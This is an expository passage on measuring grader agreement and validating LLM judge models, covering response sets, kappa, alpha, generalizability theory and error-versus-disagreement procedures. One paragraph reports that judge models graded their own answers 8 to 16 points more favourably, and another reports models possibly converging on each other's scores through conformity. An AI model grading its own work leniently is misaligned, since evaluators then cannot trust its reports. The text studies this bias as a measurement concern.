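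## Collecting grades when more than one grade is reasonable

Even with a good answer key and a stated foil, a grader can find two marks reasonable for the same answer. The answer "Traffic rose, and the service was on the new configuration" is correct if the second half is only background, but incorrect if it means the configuration had changed since Monday. Many graders will notice both readings, but most grading forms allow only one mark.

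Such a form uses *forced choice*, which requires the grader to pick exactly one mark. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, recommend asking instead for a *response set*, which is all the marks the grader considers reasonable. With two marks there are three possible response sets: only "correct," only "incorrect," or both. Their paper is about validating judge models, or checking a model's grades against people's before relying on the model.

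### What a single mark hides

Suppose 30% of graders accept only "correct" for the answer above, 10% accept only "incorrect," and 60% find both reasonable. When people in the last group have to choose, a third of them pick "correct." A judge model, run many times on the same answer, gives the three response sets in the same proportions, but when it finds both marks reasonable and has to choose one, it always picks "correct."

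| | People | Judge model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accept only "correct" | 30% | 30% |
| Accept only "incorrect" | 10% | 10% |
| Accept both | 60% | 60% |
| **Pick "correct" under forced choice** | **50%** | **90%** |
| Include "correct" in the response set | 90% | 90% |
| Include "incorrect" in the response set | 70% | 70% |

Someone who saw only the forced choices would conclude that the judge model is far too lenient. The response sets show that it differs from people only in how it breaks ties. (The last two rows add up to more than 100% because a grader who accepts both marks counts in each.)

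We can't work out the response sets from forced choices alone. Suppose we know that 50% of graders picked "correct," and that graders who find both marks reasonable pick "correct" a third of the time. The share who find both reasonable could still be anything from 0% to 75%. At 0%, half the graders accept only "correct" and half accept only "incorrect," so something about the question or the instructions probably needs fixing. At 75%, every grader accepts "correct," so there is hardly any dispute.

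### Where a recorded grade comes from

In an earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), the researchers write the shares of graders picking each mark as

O = F(Eθ*)

- θ* lists the share of graders who hold each response set when they grade carefully. It represents real differences of interpretation.
- E represents slips. Each entry is the probability that a grader records one response set when careful grading would have led to another.
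- F represents how graders choose when forced. Each entry is the probability of picking a certain mark, given the response set.
- O lists the share of graders who end up picking each mark.

In the example, θ* is (0.3, 0.1, 0.6). If nobody slips, E changes nothing, and for people F gives

- picking "correct": 1 × 0.3 + 0 × 0.1 + 1/3 × 0.6 = 0.5
- picking "incorrect": 0 × 0.3 + 1 × 0.1 + 2/3 × 0.6 = 0.5

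For the judge model, the fractions 1/3 and 2/3 become 1 and 0, and the results are 0.9 and 0.1.

If a tenth of the people who would accept both marks overlook the reading on which the answer is wrong, they will consider only "correct" reasonable. The response sets then become 36%, 10% and 54%, and the share picking "correct" rises from 50% to 54%. A forced-choice form records only that share, so an evaluator can't tell how much of it comes from such slips.

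Guerdan and colleagues prove that, even without slips, θ* can be recovered from O only if the task is *fully specified*, meaning every response set has its own mark. The example has three unknown shares, but O contains only two numbers. A third mark, "depends on the reading," would solve this if graders are told to use it whenever they find both other marks reasonable. This gives the same information as asking for response sets when there are two basic marks. Asking for response sets is more practical than adding marks when there are more, because three basic marks have seven possible response sets and a five-point scale has 31.

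The model treats all graders as making mistakes at the same rates and choosing between reasonable grades in the same way, which is doubtful for explanations. A strict examiner and a lenient one could agree that two grades are both reasonable and still consistently pick different ones. This is another reason to ask for response sets, since theirs would match.

### What the study found, and whether it applies to explanations

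The final version of Guerdan and colleagues' study covers 11 rating tasks and 9 commercial models. They found that judge models chosen by standard forced-choice validation performed up to 31% worse than those chosen using response sets.

"Worse" refers to how well the judge models decided which outputs to let through and estimated what share of outputs had some property, such as being toxic. An output counts as having the property if enough graders include that mark in their response sets. With a threshold of 60%, the answer about traffic would count as correct for both the people and the judge model, since 90% of the response sets from each include "correct." With the same threshold applied to forced choices, it would count as correct only for the judge model.

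The 31% is a worst case, and the size of the problem varied between tasks. In the earlier version, which tested eight models, GPT-3.5 Turbo ranked first on one forced-choice measure of how well models judged whether summaries were fluent. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the best estimate of how many were fluent, and using GPT-3.5 Turbo instead added 28 percentage points of error. On one of the tasks about whether one statement follows from another, a single judge ranked first on both a forced-choice measure and the estimate.

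A bigger reservation is that the researchers simulated people's response sets, because the existing datasets contained only forced choices. They assumed that some fraction of the people who had picked the negative mark would also have accepted the positive one, and they tried a range of fractions. They also assumed that people who had picked the positive mark would accept nothing else, which isn't true of the people in the example above. So the 31% depends on assumptions that the study couldn't check.

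The evidence that judge models break ties differently is stronger, because the researchers could ask the models for both kinds of grade. They collected each kind ten times per item from every model. When a model had picked "not fluent" for a summary, the estimated chance that it would also accept "fluent" ranged from 10% to 53% across models.

The 11 tasks include judging whether a comment is toxic, whether a summary is accurate and whether a reply in a conversation is understandable, but none involves grading a written answer to a why-question. Only one, α-NLI, is about causes. Graders read the beginning and end of a short story and choose which of two events is more likely to have led from one to the other. In the sample item, Jenny goes to work leaving a window slightly open and comes home to a mess. A burglar getting in through the window explains this better than her husband closing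 it. The grader is choosing a cause rather than grading someone else's explanation, and the question doesn't state a foil.

The formula still applies to explanations because it doesn't depend on what people are grading, as long as they choose from a fixed list of marks rather than, say, giving a score out of 100. The 31% figure doesn't carry over. The effect could be larger when a why-question doesn't state its foil, since each possible foil may justify a different mark, and smaller when it does. Nobody seems to have measured the effect for explanations.

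### What to show the grader

Response sets are for ambiguity that an evaluator can't remove. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy*, an earlier paper from the same project, distinguishes ambiguity, where there is too little context to tell what a speaker meant, from vagueness, where a concept is poorly defined. An unstated foil makes a question ambiguous, and showing graders the foil fixes that. "Helpful" is vague, so the instructions need to define it.

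Graders should therefore see the question, the note that states the fact and foil, the relevant facts about the outage, and the answer, but not which system wrote it. A judge model needs the same material. If people see the note about Monday and the model doesn't, the two are grading answers to different questions, and we can learn little about the model by comparing their marks.

There are two exceptions. If the purpose is to test whether the question was clear, a separate group should see it without the foil and write down what they think the foil is. If nobody knows which foil the asker meant, graders should mark the answer separately against each plausible foil instead of ticking both marks, because this records how the choice of mark depends on the foil.

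The grading form for the engineer's question could look like this:

| Mark | Question for the grader | Options |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Truth | Did the cited cause happen, and did it contribute to the failure? | Yes, no, can't tell |
| Relevance | Does it explain why the service failed on Tuesday but not on Monday? | Yes, no (tick every reasonable mark) |
| Helpfulness | Would it help this engineer prevent another failure? | Yes, no (tick every reasonable mark) |

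Graders first mark whether the cited cause is true, and they mark its relevance only if it is. The helpfulness question includes the engineer's goal, and a note beside it can list what the engineer already knows.

"Can't tell" means the grader is missing a fact that somebody else could look up, such as what the traffic logs show for Tuesday, while ticking both "true" and "false" means the grader finds both reasonable. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) presents an open-source tool for grading with judge models that includes a "cannot assess" option for such missing information. Users must choose how these marks affect the score. If an answer passes on truth and helpfulness but nobody can assess its relevance, then with equal weights it scores 100% if the third mark is left out and 67% if it counts as zero.

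Autorubric sends each criterion to the judge model in a separate call, so a favorable judgment on one criterion doesn't affect the others. Three judge models and three marks require nine calls per answer. People can do something similar by marking every answer for truth before going back to mark relevance.

With response sets, graders can avoid hard decisions by ticking every mark. The form can discourage this by asking them to say briefly what each ticked mark depends on. For the traffic answer, a grader might write "correct if the configuration is background, incorrect if the answer means it changed." A grader who ticks both and can't say why probably hasn't thought enough about the answer. Autorubric also requires a reason for each verdict, although Rao and Callison-Burch warn that a language model's stated reasons may be rationalizations after the fact.

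Response sets may also take longer to collect. Guerdan and colleagues expect them to take less effort when there are only two or three marks, because graders don't have to choose between marks that seem equally reasonable, and more effort when there are many. They didn't measure this with real graders.

Worked examples can also help, but they need testing. Rao and Callison-Burch had Gemini 3 Flash grade students' answers to chemistry questions against yes-or-no criteria. With five graded examples in the prompt, its accuracy on 819 decisions rose from 78.0% to 80.7%. The examples corrected 54 decisions but made 32 correct ones wrong. For why-questions, it seems sensible to include at least one example in which both marks are reasonable, since graders may otherwise assume they should always tick just one.

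### Which criteria cause the most disagreement

Rao and Callison-Burch also had two judge models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, grade reports by three AI research assistants. The reports answered 65 questions about AI research, and the judges graded them on 931 yes-or-no criteria written by experts. The judges agreed on 78.5% of their verdicts, a figure not corrected for chance agreement.

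The graders disagreed on 27.9% of the verdicts about critical analysis, but on only 14% to 15% of those about listing items or going into depth. These categories are rough, because the researchers sorted the criteria by keywords and one criterion could fall into several categories. Still, one would expect a similar gap for explanations. Checking whether an answer mentions traffic is like checking a list, while deciding whether traffic explains the difference from Monday takes more analysis. If the pattern holds for explanations, evaluators should spend most of their extra grading on relevance and helpfulness.

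These figures don't show how much of the disagreement was reasonable. Each judge had to give a single verdict, so two judges that each saw a case for both "yes" and "no" could have disagreed just by picking different ones.

The choice of judge affected the scores considerably. OpenAI's research assistant met 62% of the criteria, weighted by importance, when Claude was the judge and 77% when Gemini was. Both judges ranked Google's assistant first and OpenAI's second, but the difference between the two was statistically significant only with Claude as the judge.

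In another test, Gemini 3 Flash graded 100 artificial chatbot conversations. It matched the reference label 87% of the time on factual accuracy, which had two options. On four criteria with graded scales, including helpfulness, it matched exactly only 38% to 58% of the time but was within one step 85% to 93% of the time. Exact matches are harder to get on longer scales, so this doesn't prove that helpfulness is harder to judge than accuracy. But the results suggest that a fine scale for helpfulness would mostly add disagreements about neighboring grades.

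### Grading the same answer more than once

A judge model can also give the same response different scores on different runs. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) reports a test of 12 judge models on a sample of 5,000 prompts and their responses. Each model scored the same response ten times, with only the random seed changing. The scores varied between runs and clustered near the top of the scale, so they often failed to separate better responses from worse ones. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) also found that judge models' scores changed between runs, and they describe the ratings as "almost arbitrary in the worst case." Newer models may be more consistent, but this is easy to check by running the judge several times on a sample.

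People can regrade a sample too, ideally some days later and without seeing their first marks. If a grader's response set changes, their written reasons may show whether they made a mistake or noticed a new reading.

Repeating the grading mainly helps with slips. If a grader slips on 10% of marks, independently each time, a majority of three attempts will be wrong only 2.8% of the time. But repetition can't reveal a habit. A judge model that always picks "correct" when both marks are reasonable may give "correct" ten times out of ten and look completely certain. Asking the same model for response sets would reveal the tie. Using several models also helps, since they are less likely to share habits.

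Taking a majority vote over one grader's repeated attempts is safer than taking one across graders. If 60% of graders think an answer is relevant and 40% have a good reason to think it isn't, a majority vote across them keeps only the first view. Guerdan and colleagues say that one to three grades per item are too few to capture the spread of people's views. In their simulations, though, one grade per item on a fully specified task was as useful for choosing a judge as three on an underspecified one. So an evaluator with a small budget should probably add the "depends on the reading" mark before hiring more graders.

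### Checking a judge model against people

To validate a judge model with response sets, an evaluator gives people and the model the same sample of answers and instructions. The sample should include answers that are true but irrelevant, since those are easy to confuse with both good and false ones. For each answer and mark, the evaluator calculates the share of people and the share of model runs that included the mark. The error for an answer is the sum of the squared differences between these shares, and the model's overall error is the average across answers.

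An example from Guerdan and colleagues shows how this can reverse the result of a forced-choice comparison. The two marks in the table are "correct" and "incorrect".

| | Only "correct" | Only "incorrect" | Both | Picks "correct" if forced | Error on response sets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 40% | 50% | 10% | 40% | – |
| Judge Z | 0% | 60% | 40% | 40% | 0.17 |
| Judge W | 40% | 50% | 10% | 50% | 0 |

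Judge Z matches people's forced choices exactly, but only because its different response sets and different way of breaking ties happen to cancel out. Judge W has the same response sets as people and still looks worse under forced choice. (The paper gives Judge Z's error as 0.01, but its own definition gives 0.17: people include "correct" 50% of the time and "incorrect" 60%, and Judge Z includes them 40% and 100% of the time.)

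An evaluator who already has many forced-choice grades can keep them. Guerdan and colleagues suggest collecting both kinds of grade for a small subset and using those pairs to estimate the response sets for the rest. In their experiments, one or two hundred pairs worked almost as well as knowing exactly how people break ties.

For instance, among the people who graded the traffic answer, 40% of those who picked "correct" would also have accepted "incorrect," and 80% of those who picked "incorrect" would also have accepted "correct." Suppose 70% of graders pick "correct" for another answer and the other 30% pick "incorrect." At the same rates, an estimated 70% + 0.8 × 30% = 94% of graders would accept "correct," and an estimated 30% + 0.4 × 70% = 58% would accept "incorrect."

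This shortcut assumes the same rates for every answer, which is risky for explanations. Everyone who knows the facts will pick "incorrect" for "hackers broke in," but the calculation would estimate that 80% of them also find "correct" reasonable. An evaluator should at least estimate the rates separately for true and false answers.

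## Measuring how far graders agree

The simplest measure of how far graders agree is *percent agreement*, the share of answers to which two graders gave the same mark. With more than two graders, evaluators usually average it over all pairs.

Percent agreement doesn't account for luck. Two graders who tossed coins to choose between "correct" and "incorrect" would agree about half the time. Carletta (1996) points out in *Assessing agreement on classification tasks* that if two people choose between two categories at random, but both pick the first 95% of the time, they will agree on 90.5% of items (0.95² + 0.05²). *Chance-corrected agreement* is agreement beyond what luck would produce, given how often each grader uses each mark.

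### Kappa, alpha and the intraclass correlation

*Cohen's kappa* corrects the percent agreement of two graders:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

With two marks, chance agreement is the product of the graders' rates of "correct" plus the product of their rates of "incorrect." Kappa is 1 when the graders always agree, 0 when they agree as often as chance would predict, and negative when they agree less often. Kappa is designed for graders who work independently and choose from the same list of marks. Its basic form counts every disagreement as equally serious.

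*Krippendorff's alpha*, named after the communication researcher Klaus Krippendorff, starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha works for any number of graders, even if some skipped some answers. It can also treat a difference between 1 and 5 on a helpfulness scale as worse than a difference between 4 and 5. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, describe five people who rated news articles on a four-point scale. Alpha for their ratings is 0.76 if the order of the points counts, but only 0.48 if every mismatch is treated as equally bad.

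Kappa and alpha also define chance agreement differently. Suppose two graders agree on 60 of 100 answers, but one marks 60 correct and the other 40. Kappa uses each grader's own rate, so chance agreement is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48 and kappa is 0.23. Alpha uses the combined rate of 50%, so chance agreement is about 0.5 and alpha is 0.20. Hayes and Krippendorff consider this a flaw in kappa, because a difference in strictness is itself a disagreement and shouldn't raise the score.

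Alpha can handle response sets too. Krippendorff's *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti* gives a version for people who may apply several codes at once. It measures disagreement between two people as the share of their combined choices that only one of them made. If one grader accepts only "correct" and another accepts both "correct" and "incorrect," one of their three choices has no match, so they disagree a third as much as a grader who accepts only "correct" and one who accepts only "incorrect."

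For numerical scores, such as marks out of 10, researchers often use the *intraclass correlation*, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the answers:

ICC = σ²(answers) / (σ²(answers) + σ²(graders) + σ²(noise))

Each σ² is a variance, which measures how much one source of variation spreads out the scores. σ²(graders) measures how much graders differ in strictness. This version of the intraclass correlation measures *absolute agreement*, while another version leaves out σ²(graders) and measures *consistency*. Suppose one grader gives three answers 4, 6 and 8, and a stricter one gives them 2, 4 and 6. Their consistency is 1 because their scores always differ by the same amount, but their absolute agreement is 0.67. Liljequist, Elfving and Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend calculating both, since a gap between them shows that some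 graders are systematically stricter. The intraclass correlation assumes that each step on the scale is the same size, which is doubtful for a scale running from "unhelpful" to "very helpful."

### Four graders and two foils

Suppose ten systems answer the question "Why did the service fail on Tuesday?" Graders A and B think the asker is comparing Tuesday with Monday, while graders C and D think the asker is comparing one region with the other. Each grader marks an answer correct if it includes the cause relevant to that grader's comparison, even if it also mentions another true cause.

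| Cause cited | Number of answers | A and B (Monday) | C and D (other region) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Traffic | 3 | Correct | Incorrect |
| Configuration | 3 | Incorrect | Correct |
| Both | 2 | Correct | Correct |
| Hackers (false) | 2 | Incorrect | Incorrect |

A and B agree on all ten answers, so their kappa is 1. So is the kappa of C and D. But A and C agree only on the four answers that cite both causes or the hackers. Each of them marks five answers correct, so chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, and

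κ = (0.4 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = −0.2

The result is the same for any grader from one pair and any grader from the other.

To calculate alpha for all four graders together, we can use the short formula for two marks in Krippendorff (2011), *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*:

α = 1 − (n − 1) × m / (c × i)

Here *n* is the number of marks, *c* the number of "correct" marks, *i* the number of "incorrect" marks, and *m* a count of mismatches. There are 40 marks, 20 of each kind. Each of the six disputed answers has two "correct" marks and two "incorrect" ones, which makes 2 × 2 = 4 mismatched pairs. The formula divides this by the number of graders minus one, so each disputed answer adds 4/3 and *m* is 8. Then

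α = 1 − 39 × 8 / (20 × 20) = 0.22

Alpha is only 0.22 because the evaluator combined marks for two different questions. Within each foil, alpha is 1, and none of the graders made a mistake. An evaluator who saw only the combined figure might wrongly blame careless graders or vague instructions.

The pooled figure doesn't show this, because alpha doesn't depend on which grader gave which rating. Suppose instead that all four graders have Monday in mind and still split two against two on six answers, once in each of the six possible ways, counting which side says "correct." Alpha is again 0.22, but every pair of graders now has a kappa of 0.2. These graders really do disagree about a single question, so stating the foil wouldn't fix the disagreement as it would in the first case.

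Calculating kappa for every pair would reveal the two camps in the first case, but not what divided them. So the evaluator should group the graders by the foil each wrote down before marking, and calculate alpha separately for each group. Grouping them by their marks instead would make agreement look higher than it is, because it puts graders who marked alike together. To deal with a similar problem when sorting items by how far people agree on them, *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) uses some people's ratings to sort the items and other people's to measure agreement.

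### Dividing up the variation in marks

*Generalizability theory* extends the intraclass correlation to more than one source of disagreement. For the outage marks, it would divide the variation like this:

σ²(marks) = σ²(answers) + σ²(foils) + σ²(graders) + σ²(answers × foils) + σ²(noise)

The first term is large if some answers get better marks than others regardless of the foil. The second is large if one foil leads to higher marks overall, and the third is large if some graders are stricter than others. The fourth, an *interaction*, is large if an answer does well with one foil and badly with another. Noise is the remaining variation, including grading mistakes.

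If "correct" counts as 1 and "incorrect" as 0, the average mark is 0.5. Each of the 40 marks is 0.5 away from that average, so the squared distances add up to 40 × 0.25 = 10. The table breaks down this total for the two cases with an alpha of 0.22.

| Source | Two foils | One foil, changing sides |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answers | 4 | 4 |
| Foils | 0 | – |
| Graders | 0 | 0 |
| Answers × foils | 6 | – |
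| Noise | 0 | 6 |

The 4 comes from the 16 marks on the undisputed answers, which everyone marked the same way, and the 6 comes from the 24 marks on the disputed answers. With two foils, every disputed mark can be predicted from the grader's foil. In the other case nothing predicts these marks, so they count as noise.

A full analysis converts these sums into variances. For the two-foil case, the estimated variance between answers is slightly below zero. Analysts usually treat such an estimate as zero, which means that a good mark for one foil doesn't predict a good mark for the other.

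The same method can help an evaluator decide how to use judge models. In a tutorial with simulated data, Kishore (2026), *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, has three models score 120 written requests, using four wordings of the instructions and running each combination five times. When one model scored the requests repeatedly with the same wording, alpha was about 0.93. But that figure doesn't show whether another suitable model or wording would have given the same scores. To find out, Kishore calculates the *generalizability coefficient*:

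σ²(answers) / (σ²(answers) + σ²(error))

The error here includes everything that could change the ranking of the answers, such as using a different model. For one run of one model with one wording, the coefficient is 0.74. Five runs raise it only to 0.78, but four runs spread over two models and two wordings raise it to 0.88. Most of the error comes from models ranking the requests differently, which rerunning one model can't fix. Kishore chose the underlying variances, so the numbers illustrate the method and don't measure any actual judge.

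Averaging over wordings makes sense because they are all meant to express the same question. Kishore notes that a wording that changes what the score measures is a different instrument. A new foil changes what the score measures, so an evaluator should analyze each foil separately. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) estimates the sources of variation separately for human and AI essay graders, and an evaluator could do the same for each foil.

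### When most answers get the same mark

Percent agreement can be high even when kappa is modest. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) had ten physicians mark five models' answers to 200 medical questions. The physicians worked independently and could abstain if they lacked the expertise. Pairs of physicians agreed on an average of 84.1% of the answers they both marked, but their mean kappa was 0.61. Each question had one blank to fill in, so even questions with a single intended answer can produce this much disagreement.

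The gap between raw agreement and kappa depends on how lopsided the marks are. The physicians agreed on 89.1% of the answers from a small model, Gemma 3 4B, and 82.9% of those from the larger Gemma 3 27B, yet kappa was lower for the small model (0.62 against 0.66). Most of the small model's answers were wrong, so two physicians would often both mark an answer "incorrect" by chance. Working backward from the averages gives a chance agreement of roughly 71% for the small model and 50% for the large one.

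*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) contains a more extreme case. Two people checked whether 100 edited stories had changed in the intended way. One said yes to all 100 and the other to 98, so they agreed 98% of the time. But because the first person always said yes, the agreement expected by chance was also 98%, so kappa was zero.

That zero doesn't show that the two people were bad at the task, because the sample had so few possible failures that it gave little evidence of whether they could recognize one. The same would happen if nearly all the answers to the outage question cited traffic. Adding more false or irrelevant answers would test the graders better, but the agreement figure would then apply to the new mix.

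Some researchers also report *PABAK*, a version of kappa that adjusts for lopsided marks. With two marks, it is 2 × observed agreement − 1, which assumes that chance agreement is always 50%. It gives 0.96 for the 98% case. Hayes and Krippendorff criticize an older measure that uses the same formula for two marks, because it depends on how many marks the form offers and not on how often graders use them. A high PABAK shows that the two graders rarely disagreed, which percent agreement already shows. It seems best to report percent agreement and a chance-corrected figure, along with how many times each grader used each mark.

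The gap between the percentage of exact matches and kappa also varies between tests. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) evaluated 21 judge models and found that the percentage exceeded kappa (multiplied by 100) by an average of 38.6 points on one test and 10.2 on another. So 85% agreement on one test may not mean the same thing as 85% agreement on another.

An evaluator who compares a judge model with people also has to measure both against the same kind of reference. In Philipp and colleagues' study, the best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, had a kappa of 0.69 with the majority view of the ten physicians. The physicians' own kappa with the majority of the other nine averaged 0.71, slightly above the judge's. The kappa of 0.61 between pairs of physicians is not a fair comparison for the judge's, because a majority view is less erratic than one person's and so easier to agree with.

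Graders can agree often and still favor their own answers. Philipp and colleagues had five models grade their own answers, and four of them marked 8 to 16 percentage points more of those answers correct than models from other families did.

### When judges see each other's marks

Agreement usually rises when graders discuss their marks. Ipeirotis and Rizakos (2026), in *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI*, used Claude, Gemini and GPT-5 to grade oral exams at New York University. Each model scored the transcripts from 0 to 4 on five criteria. It then received the other two sets of scores and reasons, without the models' names, and could revise its own scores.

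| | Fall 2025 (36 students) | Spring 2026 (37 students) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All three gave the same score, before | 29% | 49% |
| All three gave the same score, after | 74% | 86% |
| Alpha, before | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| Alpha, after | 0.86 | 0.90 |

These figures show that the models converged, but not that their scores became more accurate. Ipeirotis and Rizakos think the models were mostly responding to reasons, because they cited the transcripts when they changed scores and sometimes left others unchanged. In one exam, a model lowered two scores after reading the others' arguments but left two others unchanged and explained why. Ipeirotis and Rizakos also point out that Gemini, the most lenient model, changed its scores the most.

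The last point is weak evidence, because simple conformity would have the same effect. In the fall, the average total scores out of 20 were 16.3 for Gemini, 13.7 for GPT-5 and 13.0 for Claude, for a group average of 14.3. Gemini's average then fell by 1.3 points, while GPT-5's rose by 0.3 and Claude's by 0.9. Each moved roughly half to two thirds of the way to the group average. Gemini's had the furthest to go, so it would have moved the most even if the models' reasons had no effect on each other and every score simply shifted toward the average. Ipeirotis and Rizakos acknowledge that they can't rule this out.

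As an informal check, the instructor and a teaching assistant also graded all 36 fall exams. The instructor's grades were closest to Gemini's. After reading the evidence from the stricter models, the instructor accepted most of their lower scores. That could mean the stricter models were right, but the instructor, like the models in their discussion, had by then seen other graders' arguments, so the agreement wasn't independent.

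Removing Gemini would have raised the alpha for total scores in the fall to 0.97, but Gemini was also the model closest to the instructor's first opinion. Ipeirotis and Rizakos kept it, partly because a lenient judge forces the others to justify their deductions.

A better test would be to have experts grade a random sample of exams without seeing the models' scores, then check whether the models' first or second scores were closer to the experts' scores. Another would be to show a judge false scores with bad reasons and see if it follows them. No one has done either study on these exams.

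Krippendorff says that graders must not communicate if we want to measure whether other people could reproduce their marks. Letting them settle uncertainties by consensus gives what he calls "deceptively higher" agreement. With a why-question, if two graders have Monday in mind and a third has the other region in mind, discussion may also lead the third to adopt the majority's marks without anyone noticing that the question was unclear. Discussion can still help graders find a missed fact or a second reading, but an evaluator should calculate agreement from the marks they gave beforehand, and should keep those marks.

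### Where the thresholds come from

Researchers often call an alpha of at least 0.80 good and treat one between 0.67 and 0.80 as enough for tentative conclusions. Carletta's paper introduced these figures to many language researchers. She took them from a 1980 book by Krippendorff, who cautioned that the acceptable level depends entirely on how the researcher wants to use the data. *A Corpus-Based Investigation of Definite Description Use* cites Carletta but gives the lower limit as 0.68.

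Other fields use other limits. *Validation of a Small Language Model for DSM-5 Substance Category Classification* (2026) sets out a common scale for kappa by Landis and Koch, in which agreement is "moderate" from 0.41 to 0.60, "substantial" up to 0.80 and "almost perfect" above that. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs Do Not Guarantee* (2025) uses a minimum kappa of 0.60 but notes that many texts recommend 0.80. So the physicians' mean kappa of 0.61 is substantial on the Landis and Koch scale and meets the 0.60 minimum, but it is too low for even tentative conclusions by the standard that Carletta reports.

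These limits are conventions, since no calculation shows that data become trustworthy at 0.80. How much disagreement is tolerable depends on how the evaluator will use the marks. In Kishore's simulated data, a single human grader has a reliability of 0.69, but the average of three has a reliability of 0.87. The same graders could therefore be good enough for a ranking based on averages but not for deciding whether a particular answer passes. Averaging wouldn't help with the outage marks, though, because every disputed answer would get an average of 0.5, which is wrong for both foils.

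### How many answers and graders

An agreement figure from a small sample is very uncertain. Evaluators can estimate the uncertainty by *bootstrapping*, drawing many new samples from the original answers, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the figure each time. The middle 95% of the results form a 95% confidence interval. For the ten answers to the outage question, the pooled alpha of 0.22 has an interval from about −0.2 to 0.6. With 200 answers in the same proportions, alpha would be 0.20 and the interval roughly 0.11 to 0.29, a more precise estimate that would still mix two questions.

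When alpha must meet a minimum, its confidence interval can matter more than the estimate. For the news articles with an alpha of 0.76, Hayes and Krippendorff report an interval from 0.71 to 0.81. They estimate a 95% chance that the true value is below a minimum of 0.80, but only about a 1% chance that it is below a minimum of 0.70.

The number of answers needed depends partly on how often graders use the rarest mark. *Sample Size and Decision Rules*, part of the manual for the text-analysis program ATLAS.ti, gives a rule of thumb: have enough data for at least five chance agreements on each mark. If two graders each use a mark half the time, they will agree on it by chance for a quarter of the answers, so 20 answers are enough. If each uses it 10% of the time, they will agree on it by chance for 1% of the answers, so the rule requires 500.

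*Improving the reliability of measurements in orthopaedics and sports medicine* recommends at least 30 varied cases and three raters for the intraclass correlation. Variety matters because the correlation compares differences between answers with differences between graders. If all the answers are about equally good, the correlation will be low even when the graders' scores are close.

Grading more answers doesn't make up for having few graders. Philipp and colleagues' intervals come from resampling questions, so they don't show how much another panel might differ from those ten physicians. Kishore uses just three judge models to estimate how much such models vary in strictness, and the 95% interval for that variance runs from 0.02 to 4.14. When two foils are plausible, each also needs enough graders of its own, unless the same people grade every answer against both.

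## Deciding whether a disagreement is an error

Adding answers and graders makes an agreement figure more precise, but it doesn't show whether anyone made a mistake. A *legitimate disagreement* is a difference between answers or grades with valid reasons on each side. Someone has to look at the reasons to tell it from an error.

### Asking people to judge their own reasons

*VARIERR NLI* (Weber-Genzel et al., 2024) introduced the first procedure for separating errors from legitimate disagreement. Annotators read two short texts and, assuming the first is true, decide whether the second is true ("entailment"), false ("contradiction") or neither ("neutral"). Four annotators gave each of 500 pairs one or more labels and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label. At least a month later, they judged whether each of the 1,933 explanations, including their own, made sense for its label, without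 being told who had written it. A label counts as an error if nobody who chose it still accepts their own explanation for it.

In one pair, the first text says that newspaper preprints might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each, and the second says they can cost as much as $5. One annotator chose "contradiction" because the first text says 5 or 6 cents, not $5. The label counts as an error because that annotator later rejected this explanation, even though two of the other three annotators accepted the explanation. Two annotators had chosen "neutral" because the first text gives no maximum price, and all four accepted their explanations.

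| Labels counted | Explanations | Different labels per pair | Krippendorff's alpha |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 1,933 | 1.76 | 0.35 |
| Those whose author still accepts the explanation | 1,712 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| Those that at least two of the other three accept | 1,601 | 1.28 | 0.69 |

Weber-Genzel and colleagues report that annotators found their own errors in 188 of the 500 pairs (37.6%). But by the strict definition only 129 labels were errors (878 before the second round minus 749 after it), too few for each of the 188 pairs to contain one. The higher figure probably counts every pair in which an annotator rejected at least one of their own explanations.

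Part of the rise in alpha comes from the method itself. Suppose three graders mark an answer correct and a fourth marks it incorrect. If the three reject the fourth grader's reason, deleting that mark leaves perfect agreement, whether or not the fourth grader was right. This affects the 0.69 figure most, because it excludes labels that other people rejected. It may also affect the 0.50 figure, because the annotators had read everyone's explanations by then, and some may have given up a reasonable minority view.

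Graders of event explanations also have to check their reasons against outside facts, because a grader can stand by a reason that is false. Someone who firmly believes that hackers caused the outage will still believe it a month later. Annotators of the text pairs rely less on outside facts because the pairs contain most of what they need.

The procedure is also slow. Each annotator spent about 26 hours on the first round and 15 on the second, and together they spent 164 hours on 500 pairs. In a large evaluation, it makes sense to recheck only the disputed marks and a sample of the others.

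### Explanations by models, and agreement for different reasons

Zuo, Plank and Peng (2025), in *EVADE*, tried to save that time by having language models write and judge the explanations. The four models, from the Llama and Qwen families, explained an average of 2.87 to 3.00 of the three possible labels per pair, compared with 1.76 for people. They also rated their own explanations highly when judging them one at a time. On a scale from 0 to 1, the larger Llama model's average rating fell from 0.85 to 0.65 when it judged all its explanations for a pair together. The models are old, but the result is a good reason to show a judge model the competing explanations before it judges its own.

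Zuo and colleagues also trained small language models on the labels to predict how 100 people would label other pairs. Removing the labels that human annotators had rejected made the predictions worse. Some of those labels may have reflected readings that a minority of people have. Whatever the reason, an evaluator should keep rejected marks on record instead of deleting them.

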